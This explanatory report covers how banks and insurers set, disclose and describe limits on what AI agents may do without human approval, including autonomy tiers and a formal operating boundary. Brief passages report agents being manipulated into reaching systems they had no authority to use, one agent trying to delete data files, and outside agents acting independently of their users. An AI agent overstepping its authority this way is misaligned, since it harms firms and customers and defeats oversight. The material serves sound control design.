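# How Financial Firms Set and Revise the Limits on What AI Agents May Do Alone

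## What an autonomy threshold is and why a firm needs one

An autonomy threshold is the limit beyond which an AI agent must stop or ask a person, or the firm's systems block it. Banks, insurers, asset managers and payment firms need these limits because they have begun to give agents work that changes accounts, moves money or affects customers. The limit may be a sum of money, a type of action, a level of confidence or some other condition that the firm can check.

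An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and act in other systems through tools, as well as to answer questions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses a similar definition in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft defines agentic AI as systems that carry out complex and extended tasks autonomously, often deciding and acting with limited human oversight.

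Agents differ from two older kinds of software, chatbots and fixed-rule automation. A chatbot answers questions. It can explain to a customer how to dispute a strange charge on a card statement, but somebody else has to act before any money moves. Fixed-rule automation, which banks have used for decades, does act. For example, a rule might refund every disputed charge below a small sum if the customer has never disputed one before. Programmers write each branch in advance, so the bank can read the rule and know what it will do, but the rule can't handle a case that nobody foresaw.

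An agent can read free text, as a chatbot does, and can also act. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) lists the abilities an agent adds to a language model: interpreting a goal and breaking it into tasks, calling outside tools and data, tracking its progress between steps, and revising its plan as it goes. Nobody writes out the agent's steps for each case in advance, so it is useful for messy work, but the firm cannot learn what it will do just by reading its instructions.

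A firm needs a threshold because of what its software has the power to do, more than because of how clever the software is. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, draws the boundary at the ability to create or discharge obligations. A simple script that can move assets may fall inside that boundary, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot commit the firm to anything falls outside it. In lending, Han points out that an agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the decision to a person, but a bank that lets the same agent refuse the loan must be able to explain and defend the refusal. Firms do not use the word "agent" this carefully. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption sceptically, partly because no clear definition exists.

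### One agent, step by step

Suppose a bank gives an agent the job of handling card disputes, in which a customer challenges a charge and asks for the money back. A customer writes that they never bought anything from a certain merchant. The agent then does four things:

1. It reads the claim, picking out the charge, the date and the reason from the customer's own words and any attachments.
2. It checks the account: the transaction record, earlier purchases from the same merchant, earlier disputes.
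3. It decides whether to refund, refuse or ask for more evidence.
4. It pays, by instructing the bank's systems to credit the account, and tells the customer.

The bank could put a threshold at any of these steps. At the reading step, it could send any claim that mentions identity theft straight to a person. At the checking step, it could confine the agent to the records of the customer who wrote, and make it stop if those records contradict each other. At the decision step, it could let the agent grant refunds but require a person's approval for every refusal. At the payment step, it could hold back any refund above a set amount. It could also keep the agent out of the payment system and have an employee execute each refund, a control the FSB lists for agents that handle transactions.

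An agent escalates a case when it passes the case to a person for a decision. A block stops the action without leaving anyone a decision to make. A bank would probably want the agent to escalate an unusually large refund, for example, and to be blocked from sending the refund to an account that does not belong to the customer.

The step at which a firm sets a threshold affects which cases it catches. A threshold at the payment step catches only cases in which the agent has decided to pay. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer, the case never reaches that step, so a bank that limits only the size of refunds has put no limit on wrongful refusals.

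The agent may also fail to keep to its limits. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news summary of the FSB's final report of October, describes tests at a large life insurer. Testers could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The tests cover only one company and give no failure rate. Still, the refund agent reads text from strangers, some of whom want money the bank does not owe them. Telling the agent to stay below a certain sum is therefore a weaker limit than having the payment system reject anything larger.

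The main kinds of threshold each leave something uncovered:

| Kind of threshold | A version for the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A person approves any refund above a set sum | Many small wrong refunds; wrongful refusals |
| Type of action | The agent may grant a refund but may not refuse one or close an account | Bad judgement within a permitted action |
| Customer group | A person handles claims from customers whom the bank has marked as vulnerable | Vulnerable customers whom the bank has not marked |
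| Confidence | The agent escalates any case with a low confidence score | Errors that come with a high score |
| Rate | The agent stops when its refunds in an hour pass a set number or total | A slow leak that stays under the line |

Several kinds of threshold already appear in guidance or in use. The FSB suggests human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, and gives a low confidence score as an example of when a person should step in. It also describes a large international bank whose agent watches for new fraud patterns and writes rules to detect them. This bank sets its threshold by type of action: the agent may propose any rule, but the fraud team must approve it before it takes effect.

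Confidence is the least straightforward of the five because a confidence score is itself an output of the software that the bank is trying to limit, whereas the payment system can check the amount of a refund. Language models sometimes produce false statements that look confident, and a confidence threshold lets these through unless the bank has compared the scores with actual results.

Firms can combine thresholds, and in most cases would have to. The refund agent might act alone only if the refund is small, the customer is not in a protected group and the day's total is still under its cap. If any of these conditions fails, the case goes to a person. A limit on a single unapproved refund is a per-action ceiling, and a limit on the total over a period is a cumulative ceiling. Han grades agents on a scale from assisting a person to acting alone. With thresholds, one agent can be at different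 points on that scale for different cases.

### The limits that finance already places on people

Limits like these are familiar in finance. Delegated authority is the power to act for the firm within stated limits, granted to a person or an agent by someone entitled to grant it. Gong points out that financial markets have long relied on delegation, with asset managers trading for clients, brokers routing orders and custodians looking after assets. Employees inside a firm work under similar arrangements, three of which resemble the thresholds above.

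A loan officer's lending limit is a threshold based on amount, and loans above it are escalated. A junior officer might approve loans of up to $50,000, a manager those of up to $250,000, and a credit committee anything larger. Banks often count what the borrower already owes toward the limit, since otherwise an officer could get around it by splitting one large loan into several small ones.

A trader's position limit caps how much of an asset the trader may hold at any moment. Many small trades can add up to the limit, so it works like a cumulative ceiling. Staff outside the trading desk usually measure the position, because a trader with a losing position has a reason to misstate it.

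Dual sign-off requires two people to release a payment. This makes one person's mistake less likely to get through, and a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

Much of these arrangements carries over to agents. Someone with authority delegates it, the limits are explicit, cases beyond them go to someone more senior, and the firm can take the authority back. The FSB even suggests that firms with many agents adapt their human-resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". In some respects an agent is easier to limit than an employee, because the firm can log each tool the agent uses and change the limit for every case at once without retraining anyone.

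### Where the comparison breaks down

A loan officer is constrained by the length of the working day as well as by a written limit. An officer with poor judgement can approve only so many bad loans before a colleague or an auditor notices, so banks have had little need to set a maximum number of loans per hour. An agent is not constrained in this way. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that the risks can "materialise at great speed", and that agents may depart from a firm's intentions before staff know or can intervene. If a bank gives an agent the same written limit as a human without also limiting its rate, the agent has far more authority than the human had.

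Agents also repeat their mistakes. If the refund agent misreads how one airline describes its charges, it will probably misread every claim about that airline. A hundred clerks handling disputes will make different errors, many of which will stay small and scattered.

Shared errors make the total loss more variable, even when the average loss is the same. Let *p* be the chance that a case goes wrong, *L* the loss when it does and *n* the number of cases. The expected loss is *npL* whether the errors are scattered or shared. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total loss (a measure of how far it typically strays from the average) is *L*√(*np*(1−*p*)). If a single flaw makes all *n* cases go right or wrong together, the standard deviation is *nL*√(*p*(1−*p*)), which is √*n* times as large, or 100 times as large for 10,000 disputes. Real agents fall somewhere between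 these extremes, but at an average error rate that a bank would accept from a department of clerks, one agent doing all the work may cause much larger losses on a bad day. The problem can extend beyond one firm. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB also warns that reliance on shared models and data could push institutions towards correlated behaviour.

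Most firms rent the model underneath their agent from another company, which updates it on its own schedule. The FSB notes that changing versions can degrade performance and that some systems are hard or impossible to roll back. In Han's experiment on credit data, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to carry it across the lender's cut-off, and the refreshed model could not reproduce the earlier refusal. The applicant was evidently close to the cut-off, so the example shows that such a reversal can happen but is little evidence of how often. A bank that replaced a loan officer would review the new officer's lending limit, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent without anyone at the bank having decided on it.

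The last difference is responsibility. A loan officer knows that ignoring a limit may mean losing a bonus, a job or a career, and that knowledge helps restrain the officer even in situations the written rules fail to cover. An agent has nothing comparable to lose. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems for banks*, describes the trouble that can follow. An agent pursuing a goal set by the bank takes an unexpected step, the step opens a weakness that staff may find difficult to spot in real time, and the damage compounds as the agent keeps working. The FSB holds that institutions and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring, and Gong likewise treats the human or the institution as the legal principal. So a firm that widens an agent's authority adds to what some person must answer for.

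### Two costs, and no agreed way to balance them

A firm could avoid nearly all of these problems by having a person approve everything, but checking takes time and money. The FSB thinks this approach may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. If an employee reworks every dispute, the bank pays for both the agent and the employee, and a customer with a plainly valid claim waits in the same queue as everyone else. Without checks, the bank may give refunds it doesn't owe and refuse customers who are in the right, then bear the cost of finding and undoing these errors. Gong describes the general problem as a trade-off between the gains from automation and the costs of trust.

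In principle the comparison is simple. Take *p* and *L* as before, but let *L* include harm to the customer. Let *q* be the share of errors that a reviewer would catch, and *c* the cost of the review, including the delay. Checking a case is worthwhile when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

This is why amount makes a natural threshold. With the other terms fixed, a larger refund means a larger *L*, and above some amount the left side exceeds the right.

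In practice, a firm has trouble estimating almost every term. A new agent has no record for estimating *p*, and a supplier's update can make an old estimate worthless. The harm from a wrongful refusal falls on a customer who may never complain, so it can be missing from the bank's figures. Reviewers miss some errors, and few firms will know how many. The inequality also treats each case separately, which is inappropriate if a single flaw can cause errors in thousands of cases at once.

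Published guidance does not specify where firms should set their thresholds. The FSB calls its practices a menu and says it does not intend to set an international standard. It recommends approval for transactions "above a certain value" without suggesting a value or a way to find one. It prefers that firms set thresholds for acceptable performance before they see the results, but acknowledges that this may be harder for agents and describes assessing them as a live area of research. DIGIT reports that the final October version remains voluntary. Practitioners tend to offer their advice as questions. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, tells banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. Two careful banks could follow all of this guidance for the same refund agent and still set ceilings that differ tenfold.

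## What firms have disclosed about their limits

By late 2026, financial firms had disclosed a fair amount about the work their agents do and how many employees use them, but very little about the limits on those agents. A bank that finds no figure in published guidance can therefore learn little from other firms' disclosures about where to set its own limits.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for describing agents and, as background, collects figures that BNY, DBS and Stripe have reported. JPMorgan describes its own governance in a letter of 22 July 2026 responding to the FSB's consultation. The insurers' own accounts are Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (November 2025) and *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026), and Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed with the US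 securities regulator in February 2026. In the table, a dash means that the account does not include the information.

| Firm | What the software does | What it does alone | What a person approves | Most it may pay or move alone | Change in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY | Many uses, built by staff | – | Release of an agent | – | – |
| DBS | Drafts corporate credit assessments | Drafting | – | – | – |
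| Stripe | Writes changes to software | Drafting a change | Each change | – | – |
| JPMorgan | Names no particular agent | – | Recommends approval for some actions | – | Still building its framework |
| Allianz, Australia | Assesses food-spoilage claims | Checks, and a proposed payout | Every payout (2025 account); rejections (2026 account) | Zero (2025 account) | Unclear |
| Allianz, Germany | Processes pet insurance claims | About half of claims | Uncertain cases | – | – |
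| Lemonade | Takes and settles claims | About 55% of claims | Claims outside the bot's authority, or that raise concerns | – | Automated share has risen |

### BNY, DBS and Stripe

BNY, a US bank that looks after assets for other institutions, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform, Eliza, and that Eliza supports more than 125 live AI use cases. These figures show scale but not what the agents may do alone, since an agent that summarises documents and an agent that instructs payments could each count as one use case. BNY also has a dedicated regime for approving releases, so somebody checks an agent before it goes into use. Approving a release is a different control from approving the actions an agent takes afterwards, such as each refund it makes.

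DBS, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. This task implies a limit, because drafting an assessment does not involve lending money. How much the limit restrains the agents depends on what the employees do with the drafts, which can't be inferred from the number of employees.

Stripe, a payments company, has the clearest approval point of the three. Its agents write pull requests (proposed changes to its software), and Stripe merges more than 1,300 of them each week after human review. Similarly, the agent at the FSB's unnamed bank proposes fraud rules for the fraud team to approve. Stripe's weekly figure doesn't show how many changes reviewers rejected or how many accepted changes later caused problems. A firm considering dropping review for small changes would need both numbers.

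### JPMorgan's account of work in progress

JPMorgan's letter is the fullest statement by a large bank, and it needs careful reading because it moves between what the bank does and what it thinks firms should do. On its own practice, JPMorgan writes that it is "actively adapting" its governance to the risks of agents, and that it is building a framework today to support more advanced agents in the future. It has identified eight practices for this framework:

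- recording which actions an agent took, and who or what set it going;
- confining the agent to the systems and data it needs;
- giving it an identity, a defined delegated authority and the least access that its purpose requires;
- checking actions as the agent attempts them, without assuming that the agent, the user or any text it has retrieved can be trusted;
- setting escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions;
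- testing the agent before release and while it is in use;
- keeping the means to halt or override it;
- making a named person accountable.

The longer descriptions that follow are mostly advice, usually worded as "firms should consider". On escalation, for example, the letter suggests that a firm might prohibit some actions outright and require human approval or dual authorisation for others, but it does not place any JPMorgan action in either group. It also recommends that firms keep a way to halt an agent, but this does not establish that every JPMorgan agent has one.

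JPMorgan also concedes in the letter that many practices for governing agents "remain nascent" and that firms do not yet apply them consistently. It has some interest in saying so, since it also asks the FSB to avoid overly prescriptive guidance, and immature practices are a good argument for flexibility. Still, a large bank would normally prefer to tell an international standard-setter that its controls are in place, so the concession probably deserves some weight. JPMorgan adds that firms using other companies' agents may depend on those suppliers for the information and technical features that governance requires. It also resists the FSB's comparison of agents to "synthetic employees" and wants firms to concentrate on the capabilities needed for attribution, accountability and oversight.

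Hsu and colleagues list JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo among the banks that already have agent-building platforms in production. JPMorgan's staff can therefore build agents while the framework for more advanced ones is still being developed. This is not necessarily a lapse, since JPMorgan may be limiting its current agents to tasks that its older controls cover well enough. That cannot be checked from the letter, which describes no actual agent.

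### Allianz: a published amount that is not a limit

Insurers give more detail, perhaps because fast payment of small claims makes good advertising. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts off the power. Seven agents divide the work:

1. A planner agent starts the process, while a "cyber agent" oversees data security.
2. A coverage agent checks that the customer's policy covers spoiled food.
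3. A weather agent confirms that there was a weather event to match the claim.
4. A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
5. A payout agent works out the amount.
6. An audit agent summarises the other agents' decisions and passes the file to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

In the company's example, a claim for AUD 250 reaches the end of human review in under five minutes.

Allianz's agents have a per-action payout ceiling of zero. A manager at Allianz's services company says in the 2025 article, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." Both Allianz articles mention AUD 500, but this figure describes the size of the claims rather than what the agents may pay alone. The 2025 article gives it as the threshold for these claims, and the 2026 article says that in 95% of cases the maximum payout requested is AUD 500.

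The 2026 article, by contrast, says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and does not mention a person approving payouts. Allianz may have begun to let the agents pay valid claims alone, or it may have described the same process less fully. Neither article reports a change. If there was one, other firms could learn from it, because Allianz would have moved from having a person approve every payment to having one review only potential rejections.

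The results are also hard to use because they measure speed, which is little indication of whether the agents were right. According to the 2025 article, claims used to take four days or more, and Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%. According to the 2026 article, the time for claims under AUD 500 fell from around seven days to less than one. Neither article reports how often employees overruled the agents. Allianz probably knows, since its management dashboards compare the software's outputs with actual claim outcomes.

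Allianz's German pet insurance business fully automated 49.7% of claims in 2025 and paid simple ones within hours. Software extracts the text from a customer's invoice, AI models validate fields such as the date and policy number and compare them with the policy, and the system sends uncertain cases to a person. This is a confidence threshold, but Allianz does not disclose the level of confidence or any maximum payment. The process looks more like a fixed pipeline that uses AI models than an agent that plans its own steps.

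These two businesses show how loosely a firm can use the phrase "human in the loop". The 2025 article calls it a core principle across all of Allianz's AI applications, and in Australia it meant an employee decided on every payout. The 2026 article defines it as designated people monitoring the AI's use, with the power to intervene or correct outcomes, so a German pet claim that nobody reads before payment can satisfy the definition.

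### Lemonade: ten years of automatic payments

Lemonade, a US insurer, has been paying some claims automatically since 2016. In December of that year, its claims bot, AI Jim, received a theft claim for a $979 coat. Claims Journal (2017) reported that within seconds the bot compared the claim with the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved the claim and sent payment instructions to the bank. This one example shows only that Lemonade's ceiling for such a claim, if it had one, was at least $979.

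Lemonade has described its bot's power to refuse claims in different ways. In an early post, the company said that AI Jim would either pay a claim instantly or call in a person. In May 2021 it was criticized over a tweet about using "non-verbal cues" in customers' videos, and Fortune (2021) reported that it denied using AI to decline claims automatically. In its own post on the subject, Lemonade's answer to whether it did this was "never!" But Mind Matters (2021), in a critical article, quotes a further explanation from the company that AI Jim could reject a claim on the basis of rules.

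The 2021 statements are compatible if Lemonade does not count fixed rules as AI. The distinction matters for governance because staff can read a rule in advance, but the customer gets an automatic refusal either way. If the early post was also accurate, Lemonade at some point allowed the bot to refuse claims, when previously it could only pay or escalate them. This is the closest thing to a documented change of limit at any of these firms, and it came to light through a public argument about something else.

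Lemonade's automated share of claims has grown too. Mind Matters quotes a filing from before the company's stock market listing, which says that its bot, AI Jim, could handle about a third of cases from start to finish without human involvement. The 10-K puts the automated share at roughly 55% of claims at the end of 2025. AI Jim passes claims to human experts if they raise concerns or if it is "not authorized to settle" them, so it has a limit, but the 10-K's description of the bot does not give it. Lemonade may have raised that limit, but the increase could also come from better software working under the same limit, a shift towards simpler claims or a different way of counting.

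The share of claims an insurer automates is a poor guide to how much money the software controls. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims and automates 55 of them. If the automated claims average $200 and the others $3,000, the software controls $11,000 out of $146,000, or about 7.5% of the money. If the automated claims average $1,000 instead, it controls about 29%. In either case, the insurer could truthfully report that it automates 55% of claims.

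### How many firms have governance at all

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) gives the figures most directly about governance and uses them to argue for its own framework. In an informal LinkedIn poll in May 2026, 88% of the finance professionals who responded said they had no operational governance framework for agents. None said they were unaware that their institution or industry was deploying agents.

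Aldridge and Krawciw do not give the number of respondents. With 25, the margin of error on the 88% would be about 13 percentage points either way. With 200, it would be about 4.5 points. The main problem is that the respondents chose themselves, which a larger sample would not fix. Aldridge and Krawciw think that people who follow AI closely were more likely to answer, so the true gap is probably wider. But the poll could as easily overstate the gap, since people annoyed by their employer's lack of a framework have more reason to vote in a poll about it.

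The wording is also a problem because respondents could be aware of agents in their *industry* while working at a firm that has none, and such a firm has little need for a framework to govern them. The poll counts people rather than firms, so ten of the answers could come from one bank. It is weak evidence for any particular percentage, but it suggests that firms without a framework are not rare.

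Aldridge and Krawciw's second figure is more reliable. They examined Form ADV filings, the disclosures that US investment advisers make to the securities regulator, for 100 of the country's largest money managers. Of these, 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of the 75 also disclosed a formal governance policy. The filings are public, so anyone can repeat the count. However, the count covers AI of every kind, and a policy may not limit what an agent can do alone. A manager may also have a policy without mentioning it in the filing, so 24 is best read as the minimum number with an AI policy of some sort.

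### Inflated claims and reports of a retreat

Adoption figures call for similar caution. Alexander and Xiao add that firms have no clear way to measure the return on their investment. In June 2026 Allianz announced that it had ranked first in an industry index of 30 insurers, which showed that agents made up a growing share of new AI deployments. That share could still be small, since a rise from 1% to 2% would count as growth. In the same announcement, Allianz reported more than 900 registered AI use cases, a total that includes other kinds of AI as well as agents.

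Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, think firms are adopting agents more slowly than the technology justifies, because regulators and other outsiders cannot easily assess them. Both views may be right, since a firm can exaggerate how many agents it has and still be too cautious about what it lets them do.

In October 2026 the press reported that several major banks had restricted or blocked AI agents. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley. The restrictions apply to outside agents that customers use, such as an assistant that logs in with the customer's username and password, although the headline suggests that the banks were withdrawing their own. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that banks had found such agents in customer accounts, that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions,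 and that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed the activity. Most of this reporting relies on unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

Mills also reports that most banks allow, or are moving towards allowing, read-only access, which lets an outside agent see an account but not act on it. This limit is based on the type of action, and it is more definite than anything JPMorgan's letter discloses about the bank's own agents. It makes sense when a bank does not know who built an agent or what its user told it to do. A bank knows both about an agent it has deployed itself, so limits on outside agents are poor evidence of how much authority banks are willing to give their own. Not all of the industry is moving in this direction. In November 2026 Lemonade told investors that "native support for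 personal AI agents" was coming soon, without saying what those agents would be able to do.

### What no firm has published

None of these accounts gives an amount above zero that a firm's agent may pay or move without approval. They also give no cumulative ceiling, no hourly rate at which an agent must stop and no confidence score below which it must escalate. No firm compares the error rate of its agent working alone with that of its employees on the same kind of case. None of the accounts gives the full history of a revision, including the old limit, the new one, the evidence for the change and what happened afterwards.

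Firms have a good reason to keep their current dollar limits secret. If a bank announced that no employee reviews refunds under $100, it would soon receive many fraudulent claims just below that amount. But this reason does not apply to error rates, abandoned limits or how the firm chose its limits, all of which would help another firm more than the dollar amounts would.

The firms themselves may not have some of the missing information. Hsu and colleagues write that many institutions struggle to state consistently which agents they have in production, what those agents may do and what contains them. They add that no published standard specifies how to state an agent's permissions in a form that others can test. They have a motive to stress this gap because they are proposing such a standard, but JPMorgan's own description of agent governance as nascent is consistent with their account.

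## Describing an agent's authority precisely enough to limit it

Before a bank can decide whether an agent's limit should be $100 or $1,000, it has to write down which agent, job, tools and customers the limit applies to. JPMorgan Chase, in its *Response to Consultation* (the July letter to the FSB), says the central question about an agent's access is what action the firm permits, under what circumstances, under whose authority and with what evidence. The quickest approach, giving the agent a level on any of the several existing scales of autonomy, answers only part of that question.

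### Three scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are roles for the user:

1. An operator plans and drives the work, and calls on the agent when needed.
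2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its tasks.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs sign-off for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the agent's logs and has one control, an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent still has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, so a bank cannot infer that level from the agent's test scores.

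*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, applies the five roles to retail finance. An approver, for instance, signs off an application or transfer that the AI has prepared. But two of the roles differ from those in the essay. The essay's observer cannot steer the agent at all, while the review's observer watches a system that acts within boundaries set in advance. At the consultant stage, the agent leads and the human advises in the essay, but the review's summary says that the AI recommends and the human decides. A bank that records an agent as "level 3" could therefore mean that a person makes every decision or that the agent makes most of them.

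Han divides an agent's authority over the outcome into four steps: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In lending, an agent at the first step retrieves credit data, at the second recommends terms, at the third issues terms that a person has approved, and at the fourth approves, denies or prices the loan on its own. The steps are easy to apply because each matches a point in the lending process, but they don't cover what happens when the agent gets stuck.

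Hsu and colleagues propose a standard, the Agent Reliability Profile, with tiers from T0 to T4. Each tier specifies who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests | Nobody needs to, as a person is doing the task | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each started by a person | That person | Drafts one email to a client |
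| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, who is involved throughout | Fills in a loan application, pausing before each write to the bank's systems |
| T3 | Handles the whole task, and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a listed hazard | A person, after a handoff | Closes low-scoring trade-surveillance alerts and escalates any that involve a restricted security |
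| T4 | Acts with no approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |

Another status, U (unprofiled), covers any agent whose limits or fallback the firm has not specified. Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent keeps trying until it gets past an obstacle, which would be unsuitable for payments.

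The tiers do not rank agents by risk. Hsu and colleagues think a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

Approval appears on all three scales, but its position and meaning differ. It is the fourth of Feng and colleagues' five levels, the third of Han's four steps and the middle of the five tiers, T2. At T2, a person approves every material action. At Feng and colleagues' level 4, the user may choose beforehand which actions need approval, so an agent at that level could belong at T2 or T3, depending on how many actions the user chooses.

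### Why one level is not enough

A level describes how much people are involved, which is only loosely related to how much harm the agent can do. Hsu and colleagues compare two agents. One works alone but can only read data, and the other drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The first involves people less but, judged by its actions alone, carries less risk because it cannot move money. That comparison could change if it can read every customer's income and account history, because a leak would be serious.

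The same holds for two agents at the same tier. Suppose a bank runs two T2 lending agents on the same model. One can open only the current applicant's file and handles small loans for salaried customers. The other can search the whole loan book and deals with borrowers who are behind on their payments. An officer approves every write by either agent, but a mistake by the second could expose far more data or hurt people who are less able to recover from it.

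Listing an agent's model, tools and customers may still not describe it fully, because the way agents are arranged can also change the decisions. Han gave a small language model 32 invented cases in credit, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio rebalancing. In one arrangement a single agent decided each case, and in another ten agents passed reports along a chain to a final decider. With the randomness in the model's output set to zero, each arrangement gave the same verdicts every time, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases.

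The model was far weaker than those a bank would probably use, and the roles Han wrote for the agents partly shaped their verdicts, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about real deployments. But the result does show that rearranging agents can change decisions even when the model and the cases stay the same. A bank's description of its agents' authority therefore has to include their arrangement to stay accurate.

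*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' scale and also rates an agent as low, medium or high on twelve factors, including the actions it can take, the systems it can reach, the sensitivity of its data and how far staff can undo what it does. A single high rating puts the agent in the top risk tier, so that low ratings on other factors cannot offset a serious risk.

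This rule is sensible for deciding which agents need attention, but it distinguishes poorly between financial agents. Liu and colleagues score access to regulated data as high, so an agent that only reads loan files would probably be in the same tier as one that approves loans on its own. The bank would know that both need strict controls, but not what either should be allowed to do.

### The operating boundary

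Hsu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the parts separate. They describe a deployment, *D*, which is one agent as configured by one firm. It includes the model and version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, credentials, environment and accountable owner, and the time when that configuration was in force. A product running in a test environment with read-only access is a different deployment from the same product with access to live accounts.

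They write the deployment's operating boundary as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

*S*(*D*) is the scope of the claim that the firm makes about the agent. The five symbols cover four axes, since *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are two halves of one, and each gives testers a way to prove the firm wrong:

- *T* is the autonomy tier. A claim of T2 fails if the approval logs show people accepting whatever the agent proposes, because the agent is then working at T3 in practice.
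- *O* is the operational design domain, meaning the setting in which the agent should work: the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The claim fails if the agent carries on with a case from outside that setting.
- *A*⁺ is the set of permitted classes of action. The claim fails if the agent's credentials allow any other class, even one it has never used.
- *A*⁻ is the set of prohibited classes. Testers try to induce the agent to take these actions, and in the paper's own examples an attempt at certain ones is enough to fail.
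- *C* is the control envelope, the collection of controls around the agent, such as approval steps, payment caps, restricted credentials, logs and ways to undo a change. The claim fails if a control exists in the documents but not in the running system.

A list of prohibitions is useful even though anything outside *A*⁺ is already off limits. The classes are broad, and a firm may allow one kind of internal write but forbid another. Testers also need specific forbidden acts to try.

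Of the thresholds described earlier, rules about customer groups go in *O*, rules about types of action go in the two *A* sets, and limits on amount, rate and confidence go in *C*. The action classes don't distinguish by size, so a $20 payment and a $20 million wire are both "move funds". If a firm left the caps out of *C*, it could fill in every other part of the boundary correctly and still have no limit on losses.

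The boundary, *S*(*D*), is the core of the full Profile, *P*(*D*) = {*S*(*D*), *E*, *F*, *V*, *I*}. *E* is the evidence, with the source of each entry. *F* is a set of floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. *V* covers how long the claim holds and which changes end it, and *I* identifies the issuer, the subject and the method.

Hsu and colleagues also grade the evidence. At Level 1 the firm compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings. At Level 2 it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. Each axis gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four:

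*L*(headline) = min(*L*(*T*), *L*(*O*), *L*(*A*), *L*(*C*)).

If an outsider has verified a bank's payment caps but the bank has only asserted that its officers review proposals carefully, the Profile is Level 1 overall. Even a Level 1 Profile can reveal problems. If an agent is read-only under the policy but its credential allows writing, anyone comparing the two will find the conflict without running the agent.

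### A loan-origination agent

Hsu and colleagues use a loan-origination agent as their example of T2 but do not write out its boundary. A hypothetical bank could do so in the form they use for a coding agent and a money-laundering alert agent:

- *Tier.* T2. The agent obtains the credit file, verifies income and fills in the application. A loan officer approves each write after seeing the record it would change, and finishes the application by hand if the agent cannot.
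- *Domain.* Unsecured personal loans of $1,000 to $25,000, in one country, for salaried adults who already bank there and apply alone.
- *Permitted actions.* Read the applicant's records, compare them, draft a summary, recommend terms, and fill in the application record.
- *Prohibited actions.* Approve, refuse or price a loan; contact the applicant; move money; change its own access; create other agents.
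- *Controls.* Approval before each write; credentials that open one applicant's file at a time; one credit-file request per application, after recorded consent; a log of every tool call; a way to reverse every write.
- *Floors.* No invented facts in a file, no write without a matching approval, and a minimum success rate at spotting cases outside the domain.
- *Out of scope.* Joint applications, self-employed income, mortgages and business loans. The agent stops and passes these to an officer.
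- *Validity.* One month, or until a material change.

With this description, an employee who has never seen the agent could work out whether it may email an applicant to ask for a missing payslip. It may not, because that would be contact with the applicant. The bank might then decide that this rule is too strict, but it would be changing an explicit rule.

The table sets the same agent against the twelve action classes in the Profile. The lending examples are illustrative.

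| Action class | Example in lending | How hard to undo | This agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Open a credit file | Not applicable | Allowed |
| A2 Analyse | Compare stated and verified income | Not applicable | Allowed |
| A3 Draft for a person | Summarise the application | Fully reversible | Allowed |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest terms | Fully reversible | Allowed |
| A5 Write internally | Fill in the application record | Reversible | Allowed with approval |
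| A6 Commit internally | Record the loan decision | Semi-reversible | Prohibited |
| A7 Communicate externally | Send a refusal letter | Hard to reverse | Prohibited |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a hold on an account | Partially reversible | Prohibited |
| A9 Move funds | Pay out the loan | Irreversible | Prohibited |
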